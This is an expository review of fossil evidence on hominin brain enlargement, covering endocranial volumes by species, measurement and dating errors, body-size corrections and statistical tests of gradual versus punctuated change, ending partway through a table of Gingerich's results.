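# The Fossil Record of Brain Enlargement in Human Ancestors

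## Brain volumes and dates, species by species

The brain roughly tripled in size over the past three million years in the line that leads to living people. *Australopithecus*, a genus of small African species that walked on two legs, had a braincase of 400 to 500 cubic centimetres (cc). People today average about 1,350 cc. The evidence for what happened in between is a few hundred fossil skulls from Africa, Asia and Europe, many of them in pieces.

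The species in this section are hominins, meaning they are more closely related to living humans than to chimpanzees. *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023) puts the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at roughly 7 to 10 million years ago (Ma). Some hominins were ancestors of living people and many were side branches that died out, but often nobody can tell which is which. A larger-brained species therefore did not necessarily descend from the smaller-brained one before it.

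Brain tissue almost never fossilises, but the space it occupied often survives. A growing brain leaves an imprint on the bone around it. Researchers measure the volume of the space inside, called the endocranial volume, often from a cast known as an endocast. The brain does not quite fill this space, which also holds fluid, membranes and blood vessels. In one conversion used in *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023), the brain fills 92 per cent of it, so a braincase of 1,350 cc would hold about 1,240 cc of brain weighing some 1,280 grams. Across primates, volume in cc and brain weight in grams are so close that *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) calls them virtually identical.

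Most dates come from the ground around a fossil, not the bone itself. In eastern Africa, layers of volcanic ash above and below a skull bracket its age. The South African caves lack such ash, so geologists there use the slow decay of uranium into lead to date flowstone, a mineral sheet left by running water. Macho, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*, used this method to date the Taung child, the skull that defines the species *Australopithecus africanus*. The flowstone lies above the fossil deposit, so its age of 2.96 Ma is a minimum for the skull. Magnetism in the deposit, matched to the known history of the earth's magnetic field, sets a maximum of 3.03 Ma. Earlier published estimates for the skull ranged from 0.94 to 3.03 Ma, which is half the period covered by the table below.

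Researchers debate whether brain size increased gradually or in a punctuated way. A gradual increase is made up of many small changes over time. A punctuated increase comes in short bursts separated by long periods of stasis, in which the trait changes less than it would under random drift. In the classic theory, the bursts coincide with the origin of new species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, point out that this theory combines two separate questions: whether change is steady or comes in pulses, and whether it happens within a lineage (a line of ancestor and descendant populations) or when a lineage splits. Brain size could increase in bursts within one lineage without a new species forming. Species averages can't show whether this happened, because a single average per species hides any trend within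 it.

### Volumes through time

The volumes in the table, except the chimpanzee range, and most of the dates come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The chimpanzee range comes from Macho and colleagues. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) gives the average age of *A. africanus* and the older date for *Paranthropus*, a side branch with massive jaws. The younger date for *Paranthropus* comes from *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023), and the dates for *Homo naledi* come from Cofran and colleagues.

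| Group | Age (Ma) | Skulls | Mean (cc) | Range (cc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living chimpanzees | present | not given | 405 | 307–461 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 | 4 | 446 | 387–550 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | about 2.5 on average | 9 | 461 | 400–560 |
| *Paranthropus*, three species pooled | about 2.5–1.4 | 13 | 481 | 400–545 |
| *Homo habilis* | just over 2 to 1.5 | 6 | 609 | 509–687 |
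| *Homo rudolfensis* | about 1.9 | 2 | 788 | 752–825 |
| Early *Homo erectus*, Dmanisi (Georgia) | about 1.9 | 5 | 640 | 546–775 |
| Early *Homo erectus*, Africa | 1.6–1.5 | 4 | 825 | 750–900 |
| Later *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3–0.1 | 15 | 959 | 780–1,225 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.6–0.2 | 6 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 |
| *Homo naledi* | 0.34–0.24 | 2 | 512 | 465–560 |
| Neanderthals | 0.175–0.04 | 25 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 |
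| *Homo floresiensis* | about 0.1 | 1 | 426 | single skull |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | about 0.05–0.01 | 29 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 |
| Living people | present | over 500 | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 |

The species names here follow common usage. Tattersall and colleagues divide the fossils more finely. They place *rudolfensis* in a separate genus, call the early African skulls *Homo ergaster*, and exclude the Dmanisi fossils, *H. naledi*, and *H. floresiensis* from *Homo*.

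Three older species are missing from the table because each has only one measurable skull. *Sahelanthropus*, from Chad at about 7 Ma, had a brain volume of 360 to 370 cc. *Ardipithecus ramidus*, at about 4.4 Ma, had 300 to 350 cc, and *Australopithecus anamensis*, at about 4.1 Ma, had some 370 cc. All three fall below the chimpanzee average, so this limited evidence suggests no enlargement in the first three million years of hominin history. *A. afarensis*, Lucy's species, is 10 per cent above the chimpanzee mean but still within the chimpanzee range. De Sousa and colleagues put *Australopithecus* as a whole 20 per cent above chimpanzees, which requires a chimpanzee average nearer 375 cc than 405.

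After that, brain volumes barely changed for more than a million years. *Australopithecus sediba*, at 2 Ma, had 420 cc, less than the *A. afarensis* average of a million years earlier. Weber grouped 28 skulls from before or outside *Homo* and got a mean of 454 cc with a standard deviation of 64 cc. Brain volume in *Paranthropus* rose slightly, from a mean of 432 cc in the oldest species to 508 and 493 cc in the two later ones, and was still near 500 cc at 1.4 Ma. By then *Homo erectus*, with a brain more than 50% larger, had been living in the same part of Africa for at least 200,000 years.

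*Homo habilis* and *H. rudolfensis* both lived around 2 Ma. The smallest *H. habilis* brain volume, 509 cc, is below the largest for *A. afarensis*, *A. africanus* and *Paranthropus*. The two *H. rudolfensis* skulls both have larger brain volumes than any of the six *H. habilis* skulls. Some researchers assign all eight skulls to one species, which would then range from 509 to 825 cc. Part of the apparent jump in brain volume between species at this date therefore depends on how anatomists classify the fossils.

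*Homo erectus* has the widest range of brain volumes. With the Dmanisi skulls included, it runs from 546 cc to 1,231 cc (the largest skull from Ngandong, Java) over about 1.8 million years. The five skulls from Dmanisi, a single site, differ by up to 229 cc. In Africa, the volumes follow no clear order in time. A skull from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, 1.2 to 1.4 million years old, measures 1,067 cc. Two from Ethiopia and Eritrea, about 1 million years old, measure 995 cc each, and one from Kenya, about 0.9 million years old, measures only 700 to 800 cc.

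In Java, by contrast, the site averages rise from 917 cc at Sangiran (1.3 to 1.0 Ma) to 940 cc for the single skull from Trinil (0.8 Ma), 986 cc at Sambungmacan (perhaps 0.5 Ma) and 1,148 cc at Ngandong (0.11 Ma). Tattersall and colleagues call this trend striking, but they suspect that Ngandong may represent a separate species, which would remove much of the rise within *erectus*. Their overall Asian mean of 959 cc looks low, because the site averages in the same review, which cover 19 skulls, give a mean of about 1,030 cc.

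*Homo heidelbergensis* appears in Africa and Europe by about 0.6 Ma. Its mean brain volume is about 200 to 270 cc above that of Asian *erectus*, depending on which of those two figures one uses. Its smallest skull, at 1,165 cc, is smaller than the largest from Java and China. The narrow range in the table is not very reliable because it rests on six skulls. The pit of Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 448,000 years old, yielded 14 measurable skulls from an early relative of the Neanderthals. Their mean is almost the same, at 1,233 cc, but they range from 1,057 to 1,436 cc. Species known from only two or six skulls probably varied a good deal more than the table shows, so neighbouring species probably overlapped more too.

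Neanderthals and late Ice Age *Homo sapiens* both had larger brains on average than people have now, by 85 and 169 cc respectively in the table. The difference between the two groups is less certain. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues found almost none, with 1,459 cc for 14 Neanderthals from the last 115,000 years and 1,458 cc for 136 *H. sapiens* skulls between 300,000 and 11,700 years old. Neanderthals were also heavily built, which matters when comparing brain volume relative to body weight.

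The table's range for living people is too narrow to describe individuals. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues estimate a world average of 1,328 cc with a standard deviation of 145, which puts about one adult in six below 1,185 cc. Many healthy people today have brains that would fit in the bigger *Homo erectus* skulls.

### Two late species with small brains

Excavators found *Homo naledi* in 2013 in Rising Star cave in South Africa. Researchers combined four partial skulls from one chamber into two composite braincases of 465 and 560 cc. A more complete skull from a second chamber gave a preliminary figure of 610 cc. Cofran and colleagues date the first chamber's bones to between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Published estimates of its brain volume, which include 417 and 426 cc, come from a single skull. *The Evolution of Brain and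 Body Size in Genus Homo* dates the species to roughly 200,000 to 60,000 years ago, with possible remains as old as 700,000 years.

*H. naledi* had an *Australopithecus*-sized brain at about the same time as other hominins in Africa had brains roughly two and a half times as large. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old and usually counted as early *Homo sapiens*, measure 1,375 and 1,467 cc. If hominins had formed one lineage whose brains kept growing, populations of the same date would have had roughly similar brain volumes. Because the volumes differ so much, at least two lineages must have diverged.

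It is unclear how brain size evolved in the two small-brained species. Tattersall and colleagues think it most likely that both kept the low brain-to-body ratio of their early ancestors. Weber attributes *H. floresiensis* to island dwarfing, which would mean that its brain shrank from a larger one. Both species had small bodies, and their brains are about the size expected for *Homo* at that weight. But either history is incompatible with a single upward trend in brain size.

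The two species barely affect statistics that pool all skulls, because they contribute only a handful. Weber ran an analysis of 193 fossils with and without them, and the results differed only very slightly. A rising average across all hominins is therefore no evidence that brains were growing in each lineage.

### Did brains shrink in the last 10,000 years?

At the end of the table, brain volume falls from 1,499 cc in late Ice Age people to 1,330 cc today. Anthropologists have reported such a decline since the 1930s, but researchers dispute when it happened and, more recently, whether it happened at all.

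DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 985 skull volumes spanning ten million years. Of these, 699 are from the Holocene, the period since the last Ice Age ended about 11,700 years ago. The team used change-point analysis, which fits connected straight lines to the logarithm of volume against time and estimates when the slope changes. They found two changes early in the history of *Homo* and a downturn 3,000 years ago, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5,000 to 1,000 years ago. The fitted slope implies a loss of about 11 per cent since then. They proposed that brains shrank because people in large societies could rely on knowledge stored in the group and on group decisions, and they drew a parallel with ants.

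Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, re-examined the same data and objected first to the sample. Only 23 skulls dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Another 578 dated from the final 100-year interval, all from two collections. Of those, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who had never made the change to farming that was supposed to have caused the reduction.

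Villmoare and Grabowski then kept only *Homo sapiens* and averaged the skulls within each 100-year slice, so that the 578 recent skulls counted as one data point. They found no significant change point in the last 300,000 years (p = 0.74) or the last 30,000 (p = 0.26). Even in the full, unaveraged data, a significance test that the 2021 paper had not reported gave no support for a change near 3,000 years ago (p = 0.62). They concluded that human brain size has been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years. This conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because averaging leaves few data points, and failing to detect a change in a small, noisy series is weak evidence that none occurred.

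DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues similarly objected in their 2023 reply that a slice with one odd skull gets the same weight as a slice with hundreds. They dropped the Morton Collection, a nineteenth-century set that supplied 307 of the recent skulls, and added 144 recent skulls from elsewhere and 13 from the thin window. They then compared the 136 Pleistocene *H. sapiens* skulls, which average 1,458 cc, with their recent sample, which averages 1,304 cc. The difference was still highly significant when they replaced the recent sample with an older worldwide survey of 5,288 skulls, which has a mean of 1,349 cc. They estimated the loss at 100 to 150 cc and listed 19 earlier studies that report a decrease, by 8.5 per cent on average.

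Some of that difference may come from who is in each sample. According to the reply itself, the usual modern averages of about 1,345 cc come from samples weighted towards large-bodied European men, while 768 skulls from East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Australia average 1,300 cc. A change in the mix can move the mean by 45 cc, roughly a third of the reported loss, and the main comparison does not correct for sex or body size. But only a very lopsided Pleistocene sample would produce the whole gap, and studies within single regions, including China and sub-Saharan Africa, also find a decline.

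The case that brains are smaller now than in the late Ice Age is therefore fairly good, but the date of 3,000 years ago is much less certain. The reply concedes that the disproportionate number of recent skulls may have pulled the estimate towards the present, and comparing the two ends of the series doesn't show when the change happened. An earlier survey of more than 14,000 skulls by Maciej Henneberg did place most of the loss in the last 3,000 years, but the revised dataset has fewer than 40 skulls worldwide from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago.

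## How brain volume is estimated, and how large the errors are

Researchers can measure the internal volume of a complete, undistorted skull to within a few per cent. But most fossil skulls are broken, squashed or full of rock, so their published volumes depend partly on how researchers fitted the pieces together and filled in what was missing.

### From skull to volume

The simplest method needs an empty braincase with sound walls. The researcher plugs the holes, fills the braincase with seeds and pours the seeds into a measuring cylinder. The measured volume varies a little with how tightly the seeds pack.

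Other methods start from an endocast, a cast of the inside of the braincase. Some endocasts form naturally when sediment fills a skull and hardens. Technicians make others by moulding latex or plaster inside the braincase. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 172 specimens, reports that natural and artificial casts usually differ little. A cast's volume is easy to measure from the water it displaces, but researchers must first model any missing part.

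Computed tomography (CT) images the skull as a stack of thin X-ray slices, so no physical cast is needed. A researcher or a program traces the inner surface of the bone on each slice, multiplies the enclosed area by the slice's thickness and adds up the results. CT also works on a skull still filled with rock. The researcher can move the bones on screen, close cracks, undo bending and copy the intact side to the damaged one. Each repair requires a decision about the skull's original shape.

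When too little survives for that, researchers estimate the total volume from the part they have. They may compare the surviving piece of an endocast with the same region of a complete one and scale up. Or they may use skulls of known volume to derive a regression formula that relates volume to some length or breadth, then apply it to the same measurement on the fragment.

De Miguel and Henneberg (2001), in *Variation in hominid brain size*, measured how much estimates for the same fossil vary with the method and the measurer. They collected 606 published estimates for 243 fossils. For 75 of these fossils, which had three to fifteen estimates each, the standard deviation around each fossil's own average was 73 cc, or 7.3 per cent. That is nearly half as large as the real variation in brain volume among people today.

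That average includes both very well preserved and very poorly preserved skulls. *Revised estimates of Taung's brain size growth* (McCarthy and Zimel, 2020) lists the published range for each measurable skull of *Australopithecus africanus*. The table shows eight adults from that list, identified by catalogue number.

| Skull | Condition | Preferred estimate (cc) | Published range (cc) |
|---|---|---|---|
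| Sts 5 | complete; broken skullcap fits back on | 475 | 473–485 |
| Sts 60 | natural endocast | 391 | 384–428 |
| MLD 37/38 | back of skull, undistorted, full of rock | 440 | 425–480 |
| Sts 71 | nearly complete, distorted | 412 | 370–430 |
| StW 505 | fairly complete, distorted | 568 | 515–625 |
| Type 2 | distorted natural endocast, base missing | 457 | 457–580 |
| Sts 19/58 | back of skull only | 436 | 436–570 |
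| MLD 1 | front and sides of the brain missing | 510 | 500–650 |

Estimates for Sts 5, the best-preserved skull, differ by only 12 cc, but those for MLD 1 differ by 150 cc, more than a quarter of its volume. The preferred figures for Type 2 and Sts 19/58 are the lowest published for them, because early researchers tended to overestimate. Averaging old and new estimates would therefore keep some of that bias.

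### StW 505

StW 505, from Sterkfontein cave in South Africa, is the largest skull attributed to *A. africanus*. Informal estimates put its brain volume at about 600 cc. In 1998 Glenn Conroy and colleagues scanned the skull and got 515 cc, while measuring the water displaced by casts of it gave 482 to 536 cc. They concluded that many other early volumes must be too high, because skulls that looked smaller had published volumes at least as large. If so, the early history of brain enlargement would need rewriting.

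Two pairs of critics replied in *Endocranial Capacity of Early Hominids* (1999), an exchange in the journal *Science*. Charles Lockwood and William Kimbel argued that the scan was accurate but the skull was deformed. The left side of the forehead had caved in, the roof had flattened, and the left half of the braincase had shifted inwards. These distortions reduce the volume, and they thought 515 cc might be 10 to 15 per cent too low. John Hawks and Milford Wolpoff estimated the volume by regression instead. Using seven skull measurements, they got 598 cc. Using only the distance from the ear opening to the top of the head, they got 586 cc, with an error of 23 cc.

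The estimate of 598 cc is weak because only four skulls had all seven measurements, and four skulls aren't enough to determine seven coefficients. Conroy and colleagues also noted that only two of the four were australopithecines. They responded to the concern about damage by saying that they had already allowed for a gap between two bones that made the braincase about 16 cc too large, and that the dent in the forehead hardly mattered.

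The two sides also disagreed about whether 600 cc was plausible for the species. Lockwood and Kimbel used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It was only 5.1 per cent for the six other skulls, and adding one of 600 cc would raise it to 14 per cent, still within the 8 to 15 per cent found in living apes and people. Conroy and colleagues replied that even if they tripled the species' known variation, a skull had only a 3 per cent chance of being 600 cc or more. But that is the chance for one skull picked at random, whereas StW 505 was being debated because it was the largest. Among ten skulls, the chance that at least one would be that large is about one in four.

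Later work has mostly favoured the critics. The preferred figure of 568 cc comes from a digital reconstruction that corrects the distortion. But Conroy and colleagues were partly right about the other skulls, since the estimates for several of them have come down. With these revisions, McCarthy and Zimel put the coefficient of variation at about 12 to 14 per cent. They suggest that earlier figures for variation were so low partly because researchers often used Sts 5 as the pattern for completing broken skulls, which made the results too much alike.

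Measurement would introduce some error even if the reconstruction were perfect. De Miguel and Henneberg measured one good cast of StW 505 thirty times, using water, seeds and plasticine, and got volumes from 484 to 586 cc.

### The Taung child

The Taung child fossil includes a natural endocast of about half the brain, which researchers mirror to estimate the whole. Raymond Dart, who named *A. africanus* in 1925, estimated 520 cc. A new reconstruction in 1970 reduced this to about 404 cc, and Macho and colleagues now use 402 to 410 cc. Because the child died young and comparisons between species use adult volumes, researchers must also estimate how large its brain would have been in adulthood.

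Projections of the adult volume have varied far more, from 404 to 785 cc. Solly Zuckerman, who calculated the highest in 1928, called it "obviously ridiculous". Many early projections wrongly assumed that ape brains keep growing until the last molars come through.

McCarthy and Zimel fitted growth curves to brain volumes from chimpanzees, mountain gorillas and people of known age. They used the curves to estimate how much growth remained at 3.8 years, the Taung child's probable age at death. Chimpanzees have 99.8 per cent of their adult volume by that age, which would give Taung 405 or 406 cc as an adult. The gorilla curves give at most 415 cc and the human curves at most 430 cc.

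Macho and colleagues matched Taung to living apes by tooth development instead of age. Its first molars had come through, its second molars were still in the jaw and its third molars had not begun to form. At that stage, chimpanzees have 92 per cent of the average adult brain volume and gorillas 87 per cent. Dividing Taung's 404 cc by these percentages gives adult volumes of about 440 and 465 cc.

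These results are 35 to 60 cc above the projection from the chimpanzee growth curve. Matching by age assumes that an *Australopithecus* brain grew on the same schedule as an ape's or a person's, and matching by teeth assumes that brain and teeth developed at the same relative pace as in apes. Too few young *Australopithecus* skulls have been found to check either assumption. Both methods still rule out the old projections above 600 cc. They also make it unlikely that Taung's brain would have grown as large as StW 505's, because that would mean it had reached only 71 per cent of its adult volume at death.

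The same problem affects other species known partly from young individuals. McCarthy and Zimel suspect that adult volumes projected from juvenile skulls are generally too high. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) avoids this problem by leaving out volumes labelled as juvenile.

### Few skulls and disputed names

A third disputed skull is OH 7 from Olduvai Gorge, the specimen that defines *Homo habilis*. It is incomplete, and in 2015 Fred Spoor and colleagues published a reconstruction that raised its estimated volume. The species table in the previous section has only six measured *H. habilis* skulls, so adding 100 cc to one of them raises the species average by about 17 cc.

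The effect on the boundary between species can be larger. In that table, the biggest *H. habilis* skull and the smallest *H. rudolfensis* skull differ in brain volume by only 65 cc, less than the 73 cc standard deviation that De Miguel and Henneberg found between estimates for the same fossil. A single revised reconstruction could remove this gap. De Miguel and Henneberg doubted that anyone could reliably place a fossil on one side or other of a "cerebral Rubicon", a brain volume meant to divide one species from the next.

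Averages from small samples would be imprecise even if every measurement were exact. If volumes within a species vary by about 12 per cent, as they seem to in *A. africanus*, the standard error of the average is about 4 per cent for nine skulls and more than 8 per cent for two. The *H. rudolfensis* average of 788 cc, based on two skulls, could therefore easily be wrong by 70 cc.

An average also depends on which skulls are included. Three skulls from Kenya that many researchers call early African *Homo erectus* have volumes of 804, 848 and 900 cc and date from about the same time. Tattersall and colleagues think their shapes differ so much that a single average for all skulls given that name would be misleading.

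Macho and colleagues raise a similar doubt about *A. africanus*. They compared the shape of Taung's endocast with those of five adults, allowing for the changes that occur as apes grow up. They concluded that Taung could have grown to resemble Sts 5 and Sts 60, but not Sts 71, MLD 37/38 or StW 505. In earlier simulations of the face, however, Sts 71 had appeared to be the best match for an adult Taung, so the question is unsettled. If only Taung, Sts 5 and Sts 60 belong to the species, its average brain volume would be roughly 425 to 435 cc instead of 461 cc.

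### Errors in the dates

Fossil ages have errors too. Gingerich puts their standard error at 5 to 8 per cent of the age, so a skull dated to 2 million years ago has a standard error of 100,000 to 160,000 years. The 95 per cent range extends about twice that far on each side. Two skulls with the same published date could easily be 200,000 years apart, and researchers may have placed skulls of similar age in the wrong order.

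Some sites are harder to date. Quarrying at Taung destroyed the evidence of exactly where the child's skull had lain. One common form of uranium–lead dating needs a correction for the mix of uranium isotopes present when the mineral formed. According to Macho and colleagues, the uncertainty in that correction can exceed the correction itself in material older than 1.5 million years. They used a different pair of isotopes, which largely avoids the problem.

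Random dating errors make sudden changes look gradual. If brain volume had jumped at 2 Ma, some of the larger skulls from just after the jump would be dated before it, some of the smaller skulls from just before would be dated after it, and a graph would show a slope several hundred thousand years long. Gingerich groups skulls into intervals of 100,000 years because finer divisions would mostly record noise. A burst of growth shorter than one interval would be nearly impossible to recognise.

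### Correcting for body weight

Larger animals generally have larger brains, so part of the increase in brain volume may simply reflect larger bodies. The psychologist Harry Jerison devised a standard correction, the encephalization quotient (EQ). It divides an animal's brain weight by the brain weight expected for a typical mammal of the same body weight:

EQ = brain weight ÷ (0.12 × body weight^(2/3)), with both weights in grams.

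An EQ of 1 means a brain of the expected size. Because the exponent is two-thirds, expected brain weight grows more slowly than body weight, so a body eight times heavier is expected to have a brain only four times heavier. Jerison chose two-thirds on theoretical grounds. The surface area of a solid grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, and he thought of the brain as mapping the body onto a surface. Other researchers estimate the exponent from data and get somewhat different values.

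An *Australopithecus* with a 450-gram brain and a 40-kilogram body has an expected brain weight of about 140 grams, so its EQ is about 3.2. A person with a 1,350-gram brain and a 60-kilogram body has an expected brain weight of about 184 grams and an EQ of about 7.3. The person's brain is three times as heavy as the *Australopithecus* brain, but the person's EQ is only 2.3 times as high. With an exponent of three-quarters it would be 2.2 times as high, so the choice of exponent matters little here.

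The body weights matter more. If the *Australopithecus* weighed 30 kilograms, the increase in EQ would be only 1.9-fold, and at 50 kilograms it would be 2.7-fold. Researchers usually estimate body weight by regression from fossil bones, preferably leg bones, which are seldom found with a skull. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* notes that brain and body estimates for hominins rarely come from the same individual. Jerison and colleagues list Taung, a child, with an adult brain of 440 cc and a body of 40 kilograms, which gives an EQ of 3.13. The body weight clearly isn't the child's own. Jerison died while the paper was in review, and his coauthors could not trace the sources of all the body weights.

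Püschel and colleagues had 285 skull volumes and 431 body weights, and used rules to assign a body weight to each skull. A second method of assigning weights gave much the same results, which supports the matching, but both methods rely on the same body-weight estimates, and those can change. The American Museum of Natural History's *Body Size Not a Factor in Human Origins* describes a reanalysis of 220 early fossils, led by Mark Grabowski, which found that early hominins were generally smaller than previously thought. Lower body weights for early species raise their EQs and so reduce the later increase in EQ.

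Jacob Gardner and colleagues published the largest recent study of hominin body size in June 2026. They analysed 386 fossils from 21 species with a model that allows for evolutionary relationships, variation within species and uncertainty about which species a fossil belongs to. According to the University of Reading's *Bigger bodies were a late addition for humans* (2026), the main increase in body size came at about 2 to 2.5 Ma, with *H. rudolfensis* or early *H. erectus*. *Australopithecus* had averaged about 40 kilograms, and early *H. erectus* was the first hominin to average about 60 kilograms or more.

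The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Human Body Size Leaped 2 Million Years Ago* (2026), reports strong evidence for a jump in body size that excludes *H. habilis*, weaker evidence for one shared by all of *Homo*, and moderate support for a general rise over time. Popular Archaeology's *Evolution of hominin body size* (2026) puts this slow rise at no more than 0.99 kilograms per million years.

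Average brain volume rises by 35 per cent from *H. habilis* (609 cc) to early African *H. erectus* (825 cc). If *H. habilis* weighed about 40 kilograms and early *H. erectus* about 60, their EQs are roughly 4.3 and 4.5, so most of the increase disappears once body size is taken into account. The later increase from 825 to 1,350 cc is much less affected, because body weight on these figures had already reached about 60 kilograms. EQ still rises by more than 60 per cent after early *H. erectus*.

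### Which errors could change the picture

Absolute brain volume rose by about 900 cc from *Australopithecus* to living people, twelve times the standard deviation that De Miguel and Henneberg attribute to method. Random errors in the estimates for individual skulls could not produce this rise. A bias shared by all the early skulls would be more serious, but it would have to be enormous to explain the difference. If every *Australopithecus* volume were 15 per cent too low, correcting them would raise the average from 450 to about 520 cc, and the increase would still be 2.6-fold. The modern average is secure because researchers can measure hundreds of complete skulls.

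Damaged skulls don't seem to account for the result either. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, repeated their analysis without ten especially broken or distorted specimens, seven of them *H. erectus*, and their results did not change. They also randomly varied the dates and volumes within their likely errors, and the overall upward trend remained. Researchers leave some badly crushed skulls out of such datasets altogether. *The endocast of StW 573 Little Foot and hominin brain evolution* gives only a minimum volume of 408 cc for one nearly complete skeleton, and McCarthy and Zimel excluded it until someone corrects the distortion.

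Conclusions about single species and short periods are much less secure. Du and colleagues found that before 2.6 Ma, dating errors obscure how much of the increase happened within lineages and how much came from species appearing or dying out. After that date, the proportions still depend on how many species they recognise. Around 2 Ma, when several kinds of early *Homo* overlapped, a revised reconstruction, a new species label or a date shifted by 150,000 years could make an apparent jump look gradual, or the reverse. Du and colleagues analysed absolute brain volume because estimated body weights would have added another source of error. This makes their trend more reliable, but it doesn't show how much of the growth around 2 Ma was due to larger bodies.

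## Gradual or in steps: the statistical tests

Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, the palaeontologists who devised the theory of punctuated equilibrium, argued in 1977 that hominin brains grew in steps. Cronin and colleagues argued in 1981 that the growth was gradual. Godfrey and Jacobs (1981), in *Gradual, Autocatalytic and Punctuational Models of Hominid Brain Evolution*, concluded that the data did not show which view was right. Researchers now have more skulls and better statistics, but their answers still seem to conflict.

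"Punctuated" can mean either that brain size increased in bursts or that it increased when new species originated. The second pattern can look gradual. Each new species could start with a slightly larger brain than its parent species and then keep that brain size. If such species appeared at regular intervals, average hominin brain size would rise smoothly.

### Six models for all hominins

Du and colleagues tested the pattern for the hominin clade as a whole. They used skulls from 3.2 to 0.5 Ma, 94 of them according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. They averaged the volumes over 200,000-year intervals and compared how well six models fitted the series.

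In the random-walk model, each average is as likely to fall as to rise. In the gradual model, the steps vary in size but tend upwards. In the stasis model, the averages scatter around a fixed level. The other three models begin with stasis and switch once, to a random walk, a gradual rise or stasis at a new level. The team used the last of these, a single jump between two fixed levels, as its version of punctuated equilibrium.

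The gradual model scored best by a wide margin. It explained about 68 per cent of the variation, and every observed average fell within the range it predicted. But none of the six models included two rises with a pause between them, so the test could not have found that pattern. The scoring method also penalises complicated models, and the penalty is heavy when a series has only about 14 points.

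Average brain size across all hominins can rise because brains grow within a lineage, because a larger-brained lineage appears or because a smaller-brained one disappears. Du and colleagues found that growth within lineages made up 88 per cent of the increase when they recognised few species and 64 per cent when they recognised more. The share drops because a finer classification splits one long lineage into several species, so some of the growth within it counts as the arrival of a new species.

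Under both classifications, brain enlargement within lineages dominated from 1.7 to 1.4 Ma and from 1.1 to 0.8 Ma. The arrival and loss of species mattered most around 2 Ma, when *Homo* appeared and the southern African *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* disappeared, and again after eastern African *Paranthropus* disappeared at about 1.4 Ma. The dates of appearance and disappearance are based on the first and last measurable skulls, so new finds could shift them.

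### What steady selection would have produced

Du and colleagues then asked whether natural selection, working steadily, would produce growth at the rate they saw within lineages. They used a compound-growth formula:

growth factor = (1 + e × β)^t

Here β is the strength of selection. They set it at 0.28, the median from a survey of field studies of many traits, so a 1 per cent larger brain goes with about 0.28 per cent more surviving offspring. The term e is how readily the trait responds to selection. For brain size they used 0.006 per cent, or 0.00006, estimated from living people. The number of generations, t, is 11,110, which is 300,000 years at 27 years each.

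The product of e and β is 0.0000168, so a brain of 450 cc would grow by less than a hundredth of a cc per generation. Over 11,110 generations, though, it would grow by about 20 per cent, since (1 + 0.0000168)^11,110 is about 1.2. Nine such periods would take a 450 cc brain at 3.2 Ma to about 2,400 cc at 0.5 Ma, roughly twice the average for *Homo heidelbergensis*.

Brain size within lineages grew by less than 20 per cent per 300,000 years in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 Ma. To match the average observed rate, Du and colleagues had to halve the strength of selection (β) to 0.14, which gives growth of about 10 per cent per 300,000 years. They considered selection that weak implausible, because estimates that low in the field studies were not significantly different from zero. They inferred that selection for larger brains came in episodes too short to see in the fossil record, separated by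 stasis or random drift.

The calculation shows that constant selection of typical strength would have enlarged the brain much faster than it actually grew. Whether selection was intermittent or just weak remains open, because selection at full strength for half the generations produces the same growth as selection at half strength for all of them. An estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a field study may also still be a real effect, which would matter over thousands of generations.

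### Four phases and the width of the time slice

Gingerich merged the data from fourteen earlier studies, including the one by Du and colleagues, into one series of 233 skulls dating from 3.2 million to 10,000 years ago. He left out *Paranthropus*, *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* and treated all the other skulls as one broad lineage leading to living people.

Gingerich's test depends on how change adds up over time. If a trait keeps moving in one direction, four times as much time brings four times as much change. In a random walk, it brings only about twice as much, because many of the steps cancel out. In stasis, more time brings no more change. For every possible run of at least five time slices in the series, Gingerich compared every pair of slices and worked out which of these patterns the differences followed. Where he could not rule out a random walk, he classed the run as random.

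With slices of 100,000 years, he found stasis from 3.2 to 2.0 Ma, an increase from 2.0 to 1.5 Ma, stasis again from 1.5 to 0.7 Ma and a second increase from 0.7 Ma to 10,000 years ago. These boundaries are approximate. Some runs that show a significant increase start as early as 2.3 Ma, while some that show significant stasis last until 1.7 Ma. The second increase could have started anywhere between 1.1 and 0.4 Ma.

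The verdict on each phase changes with the width of the slices:

| Width of slice | 3.2–2.0 Ma | 2.0–1.5 Ma | 1.5–0.7 Ma | 0.7–0.01 Ma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | stasis | random | stasis | random |
| 100,000 years | stasis | increase | stasis | increase |
| 200,000 years | random | increase | random | increase |

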